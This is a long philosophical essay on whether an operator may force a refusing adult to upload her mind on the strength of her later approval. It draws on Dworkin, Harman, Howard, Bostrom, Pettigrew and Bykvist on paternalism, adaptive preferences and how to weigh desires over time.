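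The comparison works better for widening a person's options. Uploading might give the woman centuries of life, new senses and the ability to learn a language in an afternoon. But she could no longer live as one biological human among others, and if uploading were irreversible, she would lose that option permanently. Whether her options had widened overall would depend on which ones matter, and she and the defender disagree about that. A simulated paradise is even harder to assess. Its occupant could be an emperor one day and an astronaut the next, but he could not make a friend who was free to dislike him. He would also get no practice dealing with such people, so he might become less and less able to leave.

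Parents also give up control. At 18 their daughter may burn her schoolbooks, and good parents have spent years preparing her to make decisions like that. An operator could imitate them by giving the woman full control over her mind and surroundings as soon as she woke, and by keeping a body ready in case she wanted to return. Forced uploading would then be more like compulsory schooling, though the operator would still have forced an adult. The occupant of a paradise could not ask to leave if its operator had erased his memories of the outside world, because he would not know there was anywhere else to go. Even a formal handover may mean little, since the hotel-owning parents can tell their daughter on her eighteenth birthday that she is free to go after making sure that she never will.

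Dworkin accepts some paternalism towards adults. He thinks rational people would agree to it as a kind of insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and suggests an enforced waiting period before suicide as an example. He would place a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and require them to use the means that restricts liberty least. On these principles, a waiting period for people who volunteer to upload is much easier to justify than force against people who refuse. Uploading may be irreversible, whereas the woman who refuses at 40 can change her mind at 41. If the worry is that she has misunderstood what an upload's life is like, letting her talk to one would restrict her liberty less than force would.

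### Whether competence is relative

The defender can answer that competence comes in degrees. He might say that societies draw the line at around 18 only because nobody has ever been far more competent than an ordinary adult. An upload with a thousand years of experience and a much better mind might find the woman's reasons as weak as she would find a toddler's. Ordinary thinking about paternalism may also be inconsistent. *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* observes that people take weak capacities to justify paternalism towards children but not towards adults, and that John Stuart Mill opposed it even for adults who were "equally incapable of self-government". If a child's weak capacities permit others to overrule her, it seems arbitrary to exempt a 40-year-old who falls as far short of an upload as the child does of an adult.

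Dworkin discusses an older version of this argument. Some idealist philosophers held that adults share many of children's deficiencies, so whoever interferes with them is only doing what they would do if they were fully rational, and is not really opposing their will. Dworkin sees nothing to gain from disguising coercion this way, but he has some sympathy with a more modest case for interference. A driver knows the risks of going without a seat belt but insists that the bother of fastening it outweighs them. After a serious crash, he would admit that the bother was not so bad. Dworkin thinks that this driver weighs his own values irrationally, and that this gives some reason to interfere. But he observes that we are more reluctant to accept interference when people disagree about values than about facts.

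The driver is the defender's best example of an adult whose later verdict counts against his present one. However, Dworkin stipulates that the driver has ordinary plans and commitments, so an injury would spoil things he already cares about, and he could regret his choice without any change in his values. The woman's change of heart, by contrast, might come from a change in her values, in which case the upload's contentment would not show that her reasoning at 40 was mistaken.

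A person does not lose the right to decide just because someone else knows more. Schapiro points out that doctors owe adult patients the truth however little medicine they understand. Knowing more qualifies someone to give advice. Howard Cohen, a philosopher whom Schapiro discusses, wanted to treat even children this way, giving them agents who would advise them much as lawyers and accountants advise adults. That seems to give a four-year-old too much say, but it is a sensible model for how wiser uploads might treat a 40-year-old woman.

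A defender may reply that we do judge by competence, since we ask whether teenagers are likely to crash before we let them drive. Schapiro agrees that we ask this, but says the question arises only because adults already have the authority to decide which freedoms children get. Men once monopolized political power and could restrict what women did, but they never had that authority over women, and showing that women were worse at something would not have given it to them.

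On this view, knowing less than the people nearby does not make someone a child. A six-year-old alone on an island is still a child, though nobody there knows more than she does. Likewise, the woman does not become less able to make up her own mind when a cleverer being arrives. If she did, she would stop being an adult as soon as someone wiser came along, and the upload would lose her own authority as soon as she could expect to become wiser still.

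The defender could also argue that uploads might not only know more than we do but also be able to inspect and revise all their own motives. By that standard, none of our choices would be fully ours. Schapiro's account leaves some room for this, since she describes growing up as a gradual liberation from instinct, and it is hard to be sure that any adult has finished. But if lacking this power makes the woman a child, then everyone who has not uploaded is a child too. People who had already uploaded could claim to be adults, but they would then owe her a guardian's duties. An operator who had not uploaded would also be a child, and he would be forcing her to grow up based on his own guess about what adults are like.

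## Approval that the choice itself produces

In *Star Trek*, the Borg capture people and turn them into drones that share a single mind. In *Pause vs the Borg* (2026), Elmore observes that the Borg do not care how much their victims dread this, because "once the Borg rewrites them, they will want to be Borg". A lot of talk about the singularity seems to her to follow the same reasoning.

Her comparison suggests an objection to deferring to later desires. If a choice changes the person who will later judge it so that they would approve whether it was good or bad for them, their approval is no evidence that the choice was good. This applies both to people the Borg assimilate and to uploads whom an operator adjusts until they are content.

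The problem is worse for someone who defers to later wishes as an authority rather than as evidence. If those wishes determine whether a choice was acceptable, and the choice determines what the wishes will be, then whoever makes the choice also determines whether it was acceptable.

The Borg also conquer by force and leave their drones no lives of their own, so viewers have several reasons to be horrified. A defender can fairly say that an upload might approve because she liked her new life, without anyone having rewritten her. The comparison still shows that a correct prediction of approval cannot be enough by itself to justify the choice.

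The same objection applies to a case from *Star Trek: Voyager* that Tyrrell (2021) discusses. Captain Kathryn Janeway frees a drone called Seven of Nine from the Borg collective, violating Seven's right to informed consent. If Seven is later glad to be an individual, the procedure produced that gladness too. Anyone who thinks Janeway did right needs another reason, perhaps that the Borg took Seven as a child and gave her the wishes that Janeway overruled. That reason doesn't apply to the woman of 40, because nobody gave her wishes to her in that way.

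### Reasoning from later gladness

It is harder to say what goes wrong when nobody tampers with anyone. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) starts with an evening on which she could work on a paper or see a film. She reasons that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she should work. People often reason this way, and it usually seems sensible. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise, so a person can be glad without feeling cheerful.

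Harman then describes people who reason in the same way but reach conclusions that look much less sensible. A 14-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that motherhood would be easier later and that a baby now would damage her education, but also that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether to give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. Deafness has shaped the lives and characters of some of their friends, who are glad that nobody changed it. The parents expect to love Stevie as he turns out, so they expect that if they decline the implant, they will be glad they did. Finally, someone who doesn't mind being lazy and rather likes challenging authority is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army would make him tough and respectful, and he would come to value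 those traits.

Some failures of this reasoning are easy to explain. Harman imagines a drug that would make her choose terribly and be delighted with her choices, and an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made a great discovery. She would be glad afterwards in both cases, but her gladness would be unreasonable or based on a mistake. A Borg drone's enthusiasm is probably like the drugged person's. Harman sets these cases aside because the young mother and Stevie's parents would be neither irrational nor misinformed.

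She suggests that their reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes both of the following:

- She will prefer it in the future, and that preference will be reasonable.
- She will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

The principle is modelled on one about belief. If a forecaster knows that tomorrow, with evidence at least as good as today's, she will reasonably be 80% confident that a storm is coming, it seems she should be 80% confident already. She can treat her future self as an expert. A defender who says that uploads will understand the new life better than we do asks the woman of 40 to treat her future self the same way.

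Harman notes that the principle applies only once the choice has been made, since until then the agent cannot predict that she will be glad of it. As long as the woman expects others to respect her refusal, the principle gives her no reason to want uploading. But suppose the operator announces on Monday that he will upload her on Friday whatever she says. If she can now predict that she will reasonably be glad, the principle implies that she should start wanting it on Monday. It is hard to believe that announcing that he will force her could change what she ought to want.

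### Why gladness can come too late

Harman finds the girl's later gladness entirely reasonable. Ten years on, the mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and even that she would have had an easier relationship with a different child, but she loves the child she has and does not wish he had never been born. Harman therefore rejects the objection that her gladness would be a mistake because a person who knows that one outcome is better should prefer it.

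But the mother's preference is reasonable at 24 because she loves her child, and at 14, before she conceives, there is no child for her to love. Nothing at that point makes it reasonable for her to prefer the worse outcome. By 24 she has become attached to a particular person, but she need not have learned anything relevant or become a better judge.

This is also why a future self can be an expert about storms without being an expert about what to want now. Our beliefs are always meant to be true, but Harman argues that our attachments can make it reasonable to prefer something other than what is best. She thinks a person's attachment to her own character can have this effect. Someone may be glad of the person a terrible ordeal made her, but it could still be unreasonable for her to hope for such an ordeal later this year. Harman treats the army recruit similarly, although she admits that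 the fault in his reasoning is less obvious.

As an upload, the woman might have a husband she met there, friends who had never had bodies, and a character formed by decades of that life. She could be sane and well informed, and glad she uploaded because of them. But at 40 she has none of these to be attached to, so her later gladness could be reasonable without giving her any reason to want uploading now.

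Harman thinks later gladness can still be useful. Working on the paper really is the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. Her expected gladness is a good sign that she should work, unless she has reason to think it would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. This kind of deference treats later gladness as evidence, and Harman says explicitly that it can be a reason to think a choice right without being what makes it right.

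Philip Pettit raised the worry that Harman's cases refute the principle only where love is involved. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. That seems too hasty, because a principle covering only preferences that come from better knowledge might still be sound, and the upload would know what her life was like. But a defender of that version has to separate what the upload has learned from what she has grown fond of, and I doubt that even the upload could do this reliably.

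### The dispute about deafness

Harman's discussion of Stevie rests on a judgement that many people reject. She thinks that deafness limits a person's possibilities in important ways, that the distinctive experiences of deaf life do not make up for this, and that his parents should therefore prefer the implant. She still finds it reasonable for deaf adults to be glad of their lives. She also does not think that parents should remove every trait that burdens a child. She opposes changing a child's race or sexual orientation because she attributes the burdens of those traits almost wholly to prejudice.

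The philosopher Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, does not think we have enough reason to believe that Stevie's life would go better with the implant. Deafness closes off some possibilities and opens others, and the lost ones need not be better. Howard also reports that many deaf people object to calling an implant a cure, because they do not think deafness needs one and because the device does not make anyone fully hearing. Some advocates would judge an implant by whether the child gains access to any language, including sign. If early surgery keeps a child from signing, it may set back his language and emotional development even as it helps him speak.

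If these critics are right, Harman can still refute Reflection for Desires. She needs only the claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving Stevie deaf, which someone who thinks the options equally good can accept. The case of the 14-year-old girl also refutes it, without any judgement about disability. But Harman needs the stronger judgement to show that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The girl's case cannot show this, because waiting would not have been better for the child she actually has.

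### Glad either way

Suppose the woman of 40 would be glad of whichever life she got. If someone uploaded her, she would settle in and not wish she had stayed behind. If everyone left her alone, she would spend the next 20 years among people she loves and be glad that nobody had interfered.

| What happens when she is 40 | What she prefers at 60 | What deferring to that preference recommends |
|---|---|---|
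| Someone uploads her | Life as an upload | Uploading her |
| Everyone leaves her alone | The life she kept | Leaving her alone |

Deference now supports both options, and nobody can take both. The 14-year-old girl is in the same position. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and she will be glad she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist.

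Besides this symmetry, the reasoning has another problem: a choice can be unreasonable even if the person would be glad either way. In Harman's example, the girl would be glad whether she had a baby at 14 or waited, but having one at 14 is still unreasonable because her life would go so much better if she waited. So a defender can't fall back on the weaker claim that uploading is at least a reasonable choice because the woman would be glad either way. If uploading would take away most of what makes her life good, her gladness afterwards would not make it a sensible choice at 40.

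She also can't settle the choice by picking the option she would be *more* glad of. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If she had the fifth child, she would find the thought of life without it unbearable, but if she sensibly stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does. Similarly, an upload whose feelings technicians had amplified might be more passionately glad of her life than any human had ever been, but that would not settle the choice either.

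### Glad if done, regretful if not

The defender has a better argument if the woman would prefer uploading whether or not she uploaded. He can then appeal to the stronger principle that a person should do something if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. Working on the paper passes this test, assuming that Harman would regret seeing the film.

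Harman's cases of the girl and the deaf baby do not count against this principle, because the people in them would be glad either way. But she worries that if attachment can make it reasonable to be glad of a bad choice, some kind of aversion might make it reasonable to regret a good one. She considers someone whose right choice leads to being tortured, though a clear example is hard to find, since a parent who accepted torture to save her child would probably not regret it. Harman leaves open whether aversion can make such regret reasonable, although Howard reads her as rejecting the principle. If it can, someone might reasonably regret the right choice when she would reasonably have been glad of the wrong one, and the principle would then recommend the wrong one.

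Such a case would also show that approval can mislead even when the choice did not produce it. A simple explanation of the faulty reasoning is that nobody may justify an act by citing a fact that depends on the act. That explains the Borg case well, but it would not explain this one. A person with a reasonable aversion would prefer to have refrained no matter what she chose, so her preference would be a bad guide even though it did not depend on her choice.

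No one has found a clear case of this kind, so the stronger principle is the defender's most promising one. It also answers much of Elmore's objection. If the woman stayed human and wished at 60 that she had uploaded, uploading could not have produced that wish, because she never uploaded. Predicting at 40 that she would have this wish should make her reconsider.

However, to support the prediction he needs evidence of how people who refused felt decades later, which the contentment of uploads does not provide. Other people's choices can also cause regret. If everyone else in her town uploads, the shops close and her doctor leaves, she may well wish that she had gone with them. Her regret would show that staying had become miserable, perhaps because of a company that profits from each departure, but it would be little evidence of whether uploading was good in itself.

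### Comparing possible futures

While Harman considers what people should do with their own lives, Howard asks when we may do something to someone else because "you'll be glad I did it", and takes Dworkin's appeal to a child's future consent as the leading defence of such reasoning. Howard prefers to appeal to future endorsement, which requires more than being pleased with the result. For example, if a father gambles his son's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the son may happily accept the money and still think his father should never have risked it.

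The hardest case for this defence is a supposedly true story that the writer A. J. Liebling told about an old man from the Fratellini family of circus clowns. When the man was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and in old age the man blessed him for it. The father might have predicted this gratitude, perhaps because he felt the same towards his own father for doing it to him, but he still should not have broken the boy's legs.

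Howard thinks the father's reasoning goes wrong because it considers only one future. The same mistake is possible when a choice creates no new attachment. Suppose Harman had been choosing between working on her paper and spending an evening with an old friend. She would have been glad of the progress if she had worked and glad of the conversation if she had gone out, so neither prediction would have told her which was better. Harman believes that later gladness is usually some reason to think a choice right, while Howard believes that it never is by itself. Howard seems right to me, because people are glad of many of their choices, good and bad. In the original example, the prediction is informative because Harman also expects to regret the film.

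Howard proposes comparing the attitudes a person would have in each relevant future. If she would reasonably be glad that we acted, and would reasonably have regretted it if we hadn't, then other things being equal we are justified in acting. The comparison often doesn't settle what to do. Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wishes he were out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Stevie would be glad either way. Howard infers only that Stevie's parents have to decide on other grounds, not that they can't go wrong.

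The proposal is attractive to anyone facing an unfamiliar life. Hearing parents can predict their child's attitude by asking deaf adults how they feel about their own parents' decisions, without having to imagine what being deaf is like. But Howard discusses parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide, and the woman's case raises that question again.

### Preferences that adapt to fewer options

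The clown's son is an awkward case for this method because he would be glad of the outcome whether or not his legs were broken. To reach the obvious verdict, his father needs a reason to trust his son's attitude in one case more than in the other. Howard finds that reason in the idea of an adaptive preference, which the philosopher Jon Elster described in 1983. When someone's options shrink, she may come to prefer one that remains to one she has lost, without noticing that the loss caused the preference. The familiar example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour.

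Other philosophers define adaptive preferences as ones formed under oppression, or as preferences for a worse option held by people who have had few options. Howard uses Elster's version because it does not depend on a view about which lives are better. The father may sincerely believe that clowning is the finest profession, but he must still admit that breaking his son's legs will close off many other lives, because he is doing it to fit the boy for one. He therefore cannot tell whether his son's gladness will be a real endorsement or a way of coping. He would have no such doubt if his son were glad to have unbroken legs, so he should leave the boy alone. Howard thinks Stevie's mother is in a different position because she can reasonably deny that deafness significantly reduces the lives open to her son. Deafness makes some goals harder to reach, but often because of how other people treat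 deaf people.

If uploading is irreversible, the woman's approval afterwards is open to the same doubt as the clown's. She can never again live as a human among humans, so she has a motive to decide that such a life was overrated. If she stays human and can upload whenever she likes, her gladness at 60 is more trustworthy, because she has not lost the alternative. This gives the defender a reason to keep the offer open, since if he made it only once, her gladness at having refused might also be sour grapes.

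The defender can apply the same argument to the woman's refusal. Everyone who has ever lived has had to age and die, and people who say that mortality gives life its meaning may be disparaging what they cannot have, as the fox did. If uploading adds options and takes none away, perhaps we should distrust her refusal instead. This is a fair challenge to someone who refuses because she thinks it is good to die at 85. It is weaker against the woman's wish for friends whom nobody designed, since she already has such friends and is not consoling herself for lacking anything. Finding that a preference may be adaptive is a reason to trust it less but not to dismiss it, because a person with few options can still like what she has for good reasons.

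### How the change came about

The defender's best reply is that every education changes the person who will judge it. Howard makes a similar complaint about Harman's list of exceptions. If we must ignore any gladness that comes from a change in character, we can no longer defend piano lessons or camping trips by saying that the child will come to love them. Feinberg's worry that parents form the adult whose choices they are supposed to protect applies to good parents as well as bad ones. So the defender may say that what matters is how a choice changed the judge, not whether it did.

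Howard defends this position against an example from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient will sincerely approve of her new beliefs and of the treatment, but Rawls thinks her approval does nothing to justify the treatment. Howard agrees if the treatment directly implants the approval, because the psychiatrist would then be justifying the treatment by one of its own effects. But the patient might instead develop new values over time and be able to defend them on their merits. The treatment would still have caused those values, but Howard does not think that alone discredits them, since all our values have causes.

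A person's ability to defend her values is not enough to show that her approval is worth anything, though. Technicians who could upload a mind might also be able to install values in it, along with good arguments for them and a false memory of having thought them through. We would need to know whether she would have withheld her approval if her experience had been different, for example whether she would have noticed and said so if her new friends had bored her.

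**Responsiveness to reasons**, in this sense, is the most important mark of an acceptable change. It explains why a good argument differs from an electric shock, even if both lead to the same belief. But it can't be a strict requirement, since people acquire many harmless tastes without reasons, as when a child learns to like spicy food by eating it. It also doesn't solve Harman's problem, because the young mother's love responds to her child's real qualities but still gives her no reason to conceive at 14.

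Another possible mark is that **nobody with a stake in the result tampered with the judge**. A conflict of interest is a good reason to inspect the process, but the fault lies in a process that yields approval however the life turns out. By this mark, we would reject the approval produced by the Borg, who gain a drone, and by the father who wants another clown in the family. We would also be suspicious of a company that both sells uploading and edits its customers' feelings about it. But a piano teacher who benefits financially when her pupils come to enjoy the piano may still teach them honestly. And a selfless philanthropist might adjust every upload to approve because he hated to see anyone unhappy. Their approval would be as uninformative as if he had done it for money, and the same would be true if the scan made everyone placid by accident.

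The defender could also require that **the changed person be able to reject the change later**, as schooling normally allows and the hotel upbringing did not. A replica built to agree would fail this test. But someone who can reject a change may still be unable to undo it. A former pupil can denounce her school but can't get her childhood back, and an upload might sincerely condemn uploading but have no body to return to.

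If a change had all these features, the upload's approval would be worth listening to as a report on what her life was like. Her approval would not settle the choice between two futures in which she would be equally glad and equally free to complain. Attachments she formed later would also not become reasons she had at 40.

The marks are easiest to secure when a person's values change before the procedure. Suppose the woman spends five years visiting friends who have uploaded, hearing their complaints as well as their praise, and trying out their world through a headset that she can take off. At 45 she asks to join them. Her values may have changed a good deal, but nobody needs to appeal to her future self's approval to upload her, because she is asking for it now. If she still refuses, the defender must again rely on predicting that she would be glad afterwards.

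## Weighing present wishes against a much longer future

One compromise is to give weight to both the woman's refusal at 40 and her later approval, then do whatever best satisfies the two together. Temporal neutrality, the view that every part of a life deserves equal concern, seems to support something like this. But equal concern for every part favours the longest part, and an upload's life could be very long.

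### The painted wall

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom asks whether a desire matters more if someone holds it for longer. He assumes for the sake of argument that satisfying desires is good, and he counts a desire as satisfied when the world is as the person wants it, whether or not she finds out.

In his main example, Alice and Bob come into existence, live for two hours and die. Throughout her life, Alice wants a certain wall to be yellow. Bob wants it to be blue for his first hour and green for his second. The desires are equally strong and well informed, and Alice and Bob matter equally. Long after both are dead, someone has to paint the wall a single colour.

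If duration didn't matter, the three colours would be equally good, since each satisfies one desire and frustrates two. Bostrom objects that yellow gives Alice everything she wanted, while blue gives Bob only half of what he wanted. Treating these results as equal would give Bob extra weight for changing his mind. The problem gets worse if Bob's favourite colour drifts gradually from blue to green. In a sense he then has infinitely many desires, which would outweigh those of a thousand people who always wanted yellow.

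Bostrom therefore divides each life into one-minute segments and gives equal weight to segments that are alike in every other relevant way. People spend 120 minutes wanting yellow, 60 wanting blue and 60 wanting green, so yellow wins. In general,

value of satisfying a desire = sum of the weights of all the minutes in which anyone holds it.

The weight of each minute of a desire depends on the desire's strength, and perhaps on how well informed or noble it is. So, other things being equal, a desire's weight is proportional to how long it lasts. Each additional person who has the desire also adds minutes. If two more people had Bob's history, blue and green would each have 180 minutes and beat yellow.

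Choo would say that yellow does Alice no good because her wish is gone by the time it comes true, and that living in Japan does Gary no good for the same reason. Bostrom's principle is more favorable to the woman of 40 than Choo's view, because under it her years of opposition at least still count after they are over.

Bostrom uses special relativity to argue against counting only a person's most recent desire. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of a distant person's desires is the latest. If only the latest desire counted, what you owe her would depend on your speed, and you could escape an obligation with a fast enough spaceship. Bostrom finds this bizarre and concludes that desires do not gain or lose weight by being past, present or future, though he allows that a person deciding about her own life might use her own clock.

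The argument from physics does not show that the woman's current refusal to be uploaded has no special status. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other, so a rule that counted the latest desire the painter could have heard about would give every observer the same answer. An operator who uploads the woman is standing next to her, so nobody could dispute that she is still refusing when he reaches for the switch.

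### Experienced time

Bostrom measures duration in subjective time, meaning the amount of experience that takes place. His example is an upload, a mind run on a computer. If the upload runs a thousand times faster than a brain, it has a thousand hours of experience in one hour of clock time.

Weighting desires by how long they last in calendar time would give absurd results. If an operator pauses an upload and stores its mind for a century, its desires surely do not become more important during the pause. Likewise, a man who wants to be king does not strengthen his claim by sleeping dreamlessly for thousands of years. Bostrom adds that a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every step. If pauses add no weight, a slow upload's desires must gain less weight per calendar hour than a fast one's.

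Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also treat subjective time as the right measure of what someone gains from a longer life. They expect that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, so a factor of 1,000 is modest by their standards.

### Twenty-five to one

Bostrom does not apply his principle to anyone who refuses to be uploaded. The following calculation extends it to the woman of 40, and he might not accept the extension. Suppose, generously, that she has opposed uploading for her entire life. The operator uploads her anyway and runs her at 1,000 times normal speed for one calendar year, and she is glad throughout. Then

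1,000 subjective years of approval ÷ 40 years of opposition = 25.

Her approval matches her refusal after about 15 days and eventually outweighs it by 25 to 1. If the operator runs ten such copies, the ratio is 250 to 1. By this count, present wishes would almost never prevail.

What happened to the woman would also depend on who could afford more hardware. The operator could improve his moral case by buying a faster computer, and his opponents could improve theirs the same way. If the woman's friends scanned her and ran 11 unaltered copies that kept refusing on her behalf, the refusals would outweigh the approval of his ten.

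Bostrom mentions that one could divide the weight of a person's desire by the length of her life. If the woman and her upload are the same person, this would not help her, because her 40 years of wanting one thing and the upload's 1,000 years of wanting another would belong to one life, and dividing both by its length would leave the ratio at 25 to 1. If the upload is a different person, each has a lifelong wish and the two wishes get equal weight, though ten copies of the upload would still outweigh her by 10 to 1.

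He also leans towards the view that a desire counts only while the person is conscious of it. The woman wouldn't think about uploading constantly for 40 years, but a contented upload might think about it even less often. If her refusal occupied one minute in 100 of her life and the upload's approval occupied one minute in 2,500 of its life, the two desires would count equally. Her claim to stay human would then depend on how much time she spent thinking about it, which would be strange.

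### When other things are not equal

Bostrom tests his principle on a sailor called Simbad, who has always wanted a burial at sea. In the last week of his life, while fully competent, Simbad decides he would rather be buried beside his wife and relatives in the churchyard. He tells only one person, who now has to arrange the funeral. He wanted the burial at sea for far longer, yet the churchyard seems the obvious choice.

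The principle holds only other things being equal, so Bostrom can still agree for several reasons that Simbad's last wish should be followed. Perhaps Simbad always wanted a fitting end to his life and realised only in the last week that he was a husband and father first and a sailor second. His later wish might be better informed. The person arranging the funeral may only be responsible for carrying out Simbad's last wishes, even if something else would satisfy his desires more overall. And most people want to be free to change their minds until they die, so overriding Simbad would set a bad precedent. If none of these reasons applied, Bostrom would accept that someone whose only aim was to satisfy desires should bury Simbad at sea.

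These qualifications do not reliably protect the woman. The upload knows what an upload's life is like, so giving extra weight to informed wishes could push the ratio above 25 to 1. And if she refused only because she wrongly believed that uploads have no close friends, uploading might give her what she had wanted all along. The worry about precedent favours her, since few people want others to overrule them on behalf of whoever they might become. But a large population of contented uploads could outweigh that wish too.

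Simbad's case also shows that the principle favours long-held desires, which need not be later ones. Suppose another woman has looked forward to uploading since she was ten but, lying on the table at 40, says no. She has wanted it for 30 years and refused it for five minutes, and she would be glad afterwards if it were done. Under the principle, the operator should go ahead unless her refusal is extraordinarily intense. That would be wrong even if uploads ran no faster than brains.

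### Desires that the choice creates

Alice's wish for a yellow wall exists whatever the painter does. The upload's approval will exist only if the operator uploads the woman. If he leaves her alone, suppose she lives to 85 and is glad to the end that he did. The two choices then compare like this:

| Choice | Years of satisfied desire | Years of frustrated desire |
|---|---|---|
| Upload her | 1,000 | 40 |
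| Leave her alone | 85 | 0 |

It is better to upload her if the aim is to maximize satisfaction, even after subtracting the frustration, but to leave her alone if the aim is to avoid frustration.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues for the second aim. He holds that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. He writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). If he is right, the upload's thousand years of approval do nothing to offset the woman's frustrated refusal. Frustrating the upload's wishes would still be bad once she exists, so the operator would have to treat her well.

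Some examples support Fehige. Parfit imagines someone who gets you addicted to a drug and then supplies as much of it as you want. You would have many strong desires and satisfy them all, but it is hard to see how he has done you a favour. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could give digital minds desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist. If every satisfied desire made the world better, mass-producing such minds would make it much better, which seems implausible.

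Antifrustrationism also has awkward consequences. If frustration is all that counts, a wonderful life with one disappointed hope is worse than no life. A girl who takes up the piano acquires hundreds of new desires and will satisfy most of them, but not all. On Fehige's view, these new desires are a net loss, which only a benefit to desires she already had could offset. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several published critics, including Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*. But Arrhenius also proves that no theory of the value of populations can meet all of a set of conditions that each look reasonable, so any rival account of the ten copies will have some unwelcome result too.

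A middle position seems better than either extreme. New satisfied desires can make a life go better, as they do for the pianist, but they cannot by themselves justify frustrating a serious desire that someone already has. On this view, the operator's argument fails, but piano lessons are still acceptable. The view needs an exception for young children, because parents may send a frightened child to school partly for the sake of interests the child will develop there.

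### Giving weights to selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how someone should decide when her values may change. In one example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. Conservation suits her present values, and police work would frustrate her. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

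Pettigrew's answer is to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves:

V(option) = Σ P(outcome) × Σ (weight of each self × value that self gives the outcome).

The inner sum is a weighted average, so a longer life does not score higher just for being longer. Suppose the woman at 40 and the older human she would become both rate staying human at 8 out of 10. At 40 she rates uploading at 0, and the upload would rate it at 10. Staying human scores 8 under any weights, so uploading wins only if the upload has more than 80% of the weight. If every subjective year counts equally, the upload has 1,000 out of 1,040 of the weight, or about 96%, and uploading wins, but if the woman and the upload count equally, uploading scores 5 and loses.

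Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few constraints on these weights, but he discusses considerations that might help someone choose them. One is the risk of alienation. If all of a person's selves have equal weight, her present values may have so little influence that she feels estranged from her own decisions. In the woman's case, the values of her first 40 years would get 4% of the weight in deciding what happened to her at 40. Pettigrew also suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, such as by shared memories, beliefs or values. An upload 900 years later who remembered little of the woman's life and cared about other things would then get little weight.

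Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably let that hope tip her decision, and Pettigrew argues that people may likewise give weight to their own past values. If so, an upload who lived on the woman's savings might have some reason to honour her refusal, even if it no longer agreed with it.

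The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares a person's selves to a collective in which the current self makes the decisions until the next one takes over. The current self has to consider the others but may give its own values "a bit more weight". This advice is for someone making her own decision. The woman could follow it and still refuse, but if an operator picked the weights for her, he could get whatever result he wanted.

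### Judging each life from the inside

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) considers a philosopher who could teach at Oxford or play folk fiddle in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. He also considers an unmarried person who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. He proposes asking how much someone would favour each life while leading it, and ignoring how they would feel about a life they never led. His earlier article, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, draws the same conclusion about what is prudent to do.

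This can lead to a surprising conclusion. The numbers below come from one of Bykvist's abstract cases, applied here to the woman's two possible lives. Positive numbers mean she favours a life, and negative numbers mean she dislikes it.

| Life she leads | Her attitude to human life | Her attitude to life as an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | −2 |
| Upload | 8 | 6 |

She prefers human life in both rows. But she is indifferent to her life if she stays human (0) and likes it if she becomes an upload (6). Bykvist compares these two numbers and concludes that life as an upload would be better for her. If he is right, even a preference she would have either way does not show which life is better. The comparison also leaves out her dread at 40.

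Dennis McKerlie broadly accepts the solution in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (2007), but Bykvist reports that he wanted to count regret separately. Bykvist replies that a person's attitude to her life as a whole already reflects any regret in it. An upload who missed her old friends would favour her life less.

However, Bykvist simplifies the problem by assuming that the lives are equally long and that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each. *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, a later paper on changing attitudes, also assumes periods of equal length. The woman's life as an upload would be far longer than her human one and would follow 40 years of opposition, so she would have no single attitude to the whole. Bykvist says he has not solved conflicts across time or the problem of created desires.

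He also notes that a person's ideals apply even to times when she no longer holds them. Someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which she has become dishonest and no longer minds. The woman's wish to live among people whom nobody designed may be like this. If so, telling her that she will stop caring about it won't reassure her, because that is part of what she objects to.

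### Vetoes

Adjusting the weights can make it harder for the operator to win, but as long as duration counts, he can compensate by running the upload for longer or making more copies. The alternative is to treat some wishes as vetoes rather than weights. A surgeon whose patient refuses an operation does not estimate how many years the patient would be grateful for it. On this view, even a thousand years of approval cannot outweigh the woman's refusal. Bostrom's principle leaves room for this view, since he allows that an ethical theory may include more than the satisfaction of desires.

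Anyone who believes some wishes are vetoes has to say which ones. The woman can plausibly veto what an operator does to her brain, but not the colour of her neighbour's wall. Demands also seem weaker than refusals, since nobody would have to upload her because she asked. A veto may also have limits, for example if respecting it would let a plague kill thousands of other people.

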